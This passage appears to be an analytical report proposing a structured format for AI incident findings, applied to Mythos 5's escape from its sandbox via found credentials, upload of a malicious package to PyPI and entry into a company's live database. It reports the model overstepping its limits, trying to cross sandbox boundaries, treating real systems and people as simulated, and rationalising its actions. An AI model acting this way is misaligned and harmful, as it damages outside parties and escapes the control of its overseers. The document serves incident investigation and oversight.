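| What would change the finding | The next test worth running, and the result that would overturn the claim | The last step of Heuer's method |

This combination is only an illustration. No organisation uses it, and nobody has tested whether it would make incident reports more accurate.

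The grade rates a body of evidence about an effect, and the confidence level rates the basis for a judgement about one incident, so the two can differ. Good research on a feature would deserve a high grade, but an investigator who had never tested that feature in the incident should still have low confidence that it was the cause.

Each cause needs its own entry, as in the ATSB's method. Otherwise a well-documented fact, such as a configuration error, could make an uncertain claim about the model sound more reliable than it is. Authors can also write "undetermined", as the NTSB did about the motive of EgyptAir's relief first officer.

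### The package incident, filled in

The table below applies the format to Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the September report that revised the company's diagnosis. The grades and probabilities are illustrative judgements, not Anthropic's.

| Field | Environment | Behaviour | Disposition | Internal mechanism |
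|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | In a sealed sandbox, the model would not have reached outside systems | Mythos 5 published malicious software on the real PyPI and entered a real company's database | Mythos 5.1, given the same task, would not have published the package | The model registered internally that the internet was real, and a rationalising state kept it going |
| Level and scope | Counterfactual, singular | Record of events, singular | Counterfactual, singular | Counterfactual, singular, but the evidence is only an association |
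| Evidence and grade | Configuration and logs; not graded | Transcript; not graded | Simulated tasks and replays; moderate | Readings of activations; very low |
| Rivals | The model would have broken out anyway: weakened | None serious | Sincere belief in a simulation: weakened. Lack of a scope reminder: may also be a cause | Descriptions that only paraphrase the text: open. Internal doubt that had no effect: untested |
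| Likelihood | Almost certain (95–99%) | Established | Likely (60–80%) | Undetermined |
| Confidence | High, because the route out is on record | High, because the transcript shows each action | Moderate, because two methods agree but neither reran the whole incident | Low, because nobody changed an internal state |
| Access limits | An outside partner built the test | Public transcript | Only selected organisations can run Mythos 5 | Outsiders cannot read or change its activations |
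| What would change the finding | Evidence that the model could have escaped a sealed sandbox | An error in the logs | Full-length replays in which Mythos 5.1 publishes the package as often | Replays with the suspected state removed |

**Environment.** Mythos 5 found credentials during its task and had used them to reach the real internet by its 30th action. In a properly sealed sandbox, those credentials would not have given it internet access. The model might have looked for another way out, since it tried to cross a sandbox boundary in 59% of simulated coding tasks that it could not complete otherwise. But trying to escape is much easier than succeeding, so this possibility leaves only a little doubt about the environment's role.

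The prompt may also have contributed, because it did not say which systems were in scope. In Anthropic's replays, the model never stopped without a reminder of the scope, and a well-timed reminder usually stopped it. But the reminder's effect had faded a lot after three turns, and a sentence in the original prompt would have come more than 60 actions before the model decided to upload the package. It is therefore undetermined whether better instructions at the start would have prevented the upload.

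**Behaviour.** Mythos 5 published three versions of its package. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One company's scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic first reported that this took about 90 minutes and corrected the figure the next day, so even findings based on logs should carry a date and a list of corrections.

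The word "knowingly" does not belong in this finding. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note (27% of answers) than when it didn't (13%). An investigator could use the early answers to argue that the model knew what it was doing, or the later ones to argue that it didn't.

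**Disposition.** The claim should name a specific tendency, and the evidence better supports an unusual willingness to cause harm in impossible hacking tasks than an unusual tendency to reason badly. Mythos 5's rate of severely harmful actions in the simulated hacking tasks was 82%, compared with 12–39% for the seven other Claude models tested. It stood out less elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross sandbox boundaries more often, in 70% of runs, and several older models had worse average scores for biased reasoning. No production model, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated Hugging Face in Anthropic's recreation of that incident.

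To apply this to one incident, an investigator has to choose a model for comparison. Mythos 5.1 is a natural choice because it is the newer version. It took severely harmful actions in 33% of the simulated hacking runs, so the probability that such an action needed Mythos 5 is between

(0.82 − 0.33) / 0.82 ≈ 60% and (1 − 0.33) / 0.82 ≈ 82%.

Anthropic also replayed the real transcript from action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and let each model take one turn. Mythos 5 went ahead with the plan in about 77% of replays and Mythos 5.1 in about 15%, which gives a lower bound of 81%. The replays used the actual incident, but they covered only one turn, and a model that holds back on one turn may go ahead on the next. The simulated runs covered whole tasks, though not the task in the incident. A range of 60–80% allows for both limitations.

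The bounds depend heavily on the comparison model. Most of the older models went ahead in 33–47% of the replays. Against a model at the top of that range, the bounds are 39% and 69%, so an investigator could no longer call the disposition a likely cause. A finding therefore can't be interpreted unless it names the comparison model.

The grade is moderate, one step down for indirectness, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in simulated settings. Sincere belief in a simulation may also have contributed, because telling the model outright that the host was real stopped its original plan. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it was treating something as fake. In 76% of those runs it seemed to think the whole environment was simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

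The origin of the disposition is undetermined. Anthropic thinks that dropping some alignment tasks from training "likely did contribute", and its best evidence is that a branch trained with more such tasks reasoned better. But that branch used a larger set that Anthropic developed later, not just the early tasks it had dropped. Before release, Anthropic compared versions of Mythos 5 with and without the early tasks. The version without them did only slightly worse on alignment tests, and the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. The later experiment shows that this kind of training can help, but it is indirect evidence about the effect of dropping the early tasks.

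**Internal mechanism.** Anthropic's readings of activations show only an association, so as evidence for a causal claim they start at a low grade. They drop to very low because the tool that describes activations in words can produce false descriptions. Nobody has reported removing the suspected state and replaying the incident, so "undetermined" means the mechanism is untested, not that it is unlikely.

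### Objections to a standard format

A range like 60–80% may be more precise than the evidence allows, because the underlying rates depend on how researchers set up each experiment. In the single-turn replays from action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time. In five-turn replays from the same point, it took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Comparing that 45% with Mythos 5.1's 15% would give a lower bound of 67% instead of 81%, but the 67% would be meaningless because the experiments differed in length and in what they measured.

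Anthropic notes that repeated answers from the same point in a transcript tend to be similar, so running more replays doesn't always make an estimate more reliable. The company has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because they depend less on whether its automated graders are too strict or too lenient. Investigators should take both rates from the same experiment and widen the range when other experiments disagree. They should also avoid putting a probability on a claim whose meaning is in dispute, such as a claim about what a model believed, since Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Researchers can test the claim "The model would have stopped if told that the host was real" without settling that dispute.

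A developer could also fill in every field without understanding the incident. Anthropic might have rated its July diagnosis "very likely" and still been wrong. But to complete the entry, it would have had to write that the evidence came mainly from the models' own statements, that the main rival explanation was untested, and that replays could overturn the finding. Readers would then have had good reason to treat the diagnosis as provisional. Developers would have to cite a test whenever they mark a rival explanation as weakened or ruled out, because otherwise a guess entered in the form could look like the result of an investigation.

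Legal exposure is harder to deal with. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that once a victim of hacking by AI agents files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate, and must bring charges if an offence plausibly occurred. A developer's lawyers would much rather see it publish "closer to an operational failure" than "there is a 60–80% chance that our model's disposition made the difference". The US rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of civil trials does not protect developers' own reports.

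Ezell and colleagues suggest separating the information that belongs in an incident report from the information that developers should keep and give to investigators on request. A developer could then publish its findings, likelihoods and reasons, and let investigators see sensitive logs in confidence. That would protect trade secrets and personal data, but the published finding could still be used in court. If lawmakers wanted developers to be candid, they would need to limit that use while still letting victims prove their case by other means.

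Thorough investigations are also expensive. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Even so, it had time for only a limited assessment of the new incident. Few companies that use AI agents could afford this, and most can't run experiments on a model's activations at all. But filling in the form takes far less work than running the tests. A small company could write "untested" in several fields and give no probability, and its report would still be more useful than one that named a cause without saying how anyone had checked it. METR's approach of logging all incidents but investigating only the most serious would keep the total cost down. METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026, according to The Decoder, so even a short entry for each would soon make a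 useful collection.

Developers would still be grading themselves. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* observes that most details about AI's risks have come from AI companies. Outside review helps, but the developer often sets its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact this METR review of part of its August risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after its feedback but say they did not change their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check its evidence.

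Scripps News reports that redactions did limit how METR could present its more detailed estimates in a later report on how quickly Anthropic is developing its models. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, that report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

A shared format would make outside review more useful, because the developer and the reviewer could rate the same claim separately before seeing each other's answers. Suppose Anthropic gave a 75% chance that Mythos 5.1 would not have published the package, and METR gave 40%. Readers could compare their reasons to see whether METR had found a flaw in the replays, used different evidence, or trusted the simulations less. If both organisations wrote only that the disposition "appeared to contribute", readers couldn't tell that they disagreed.
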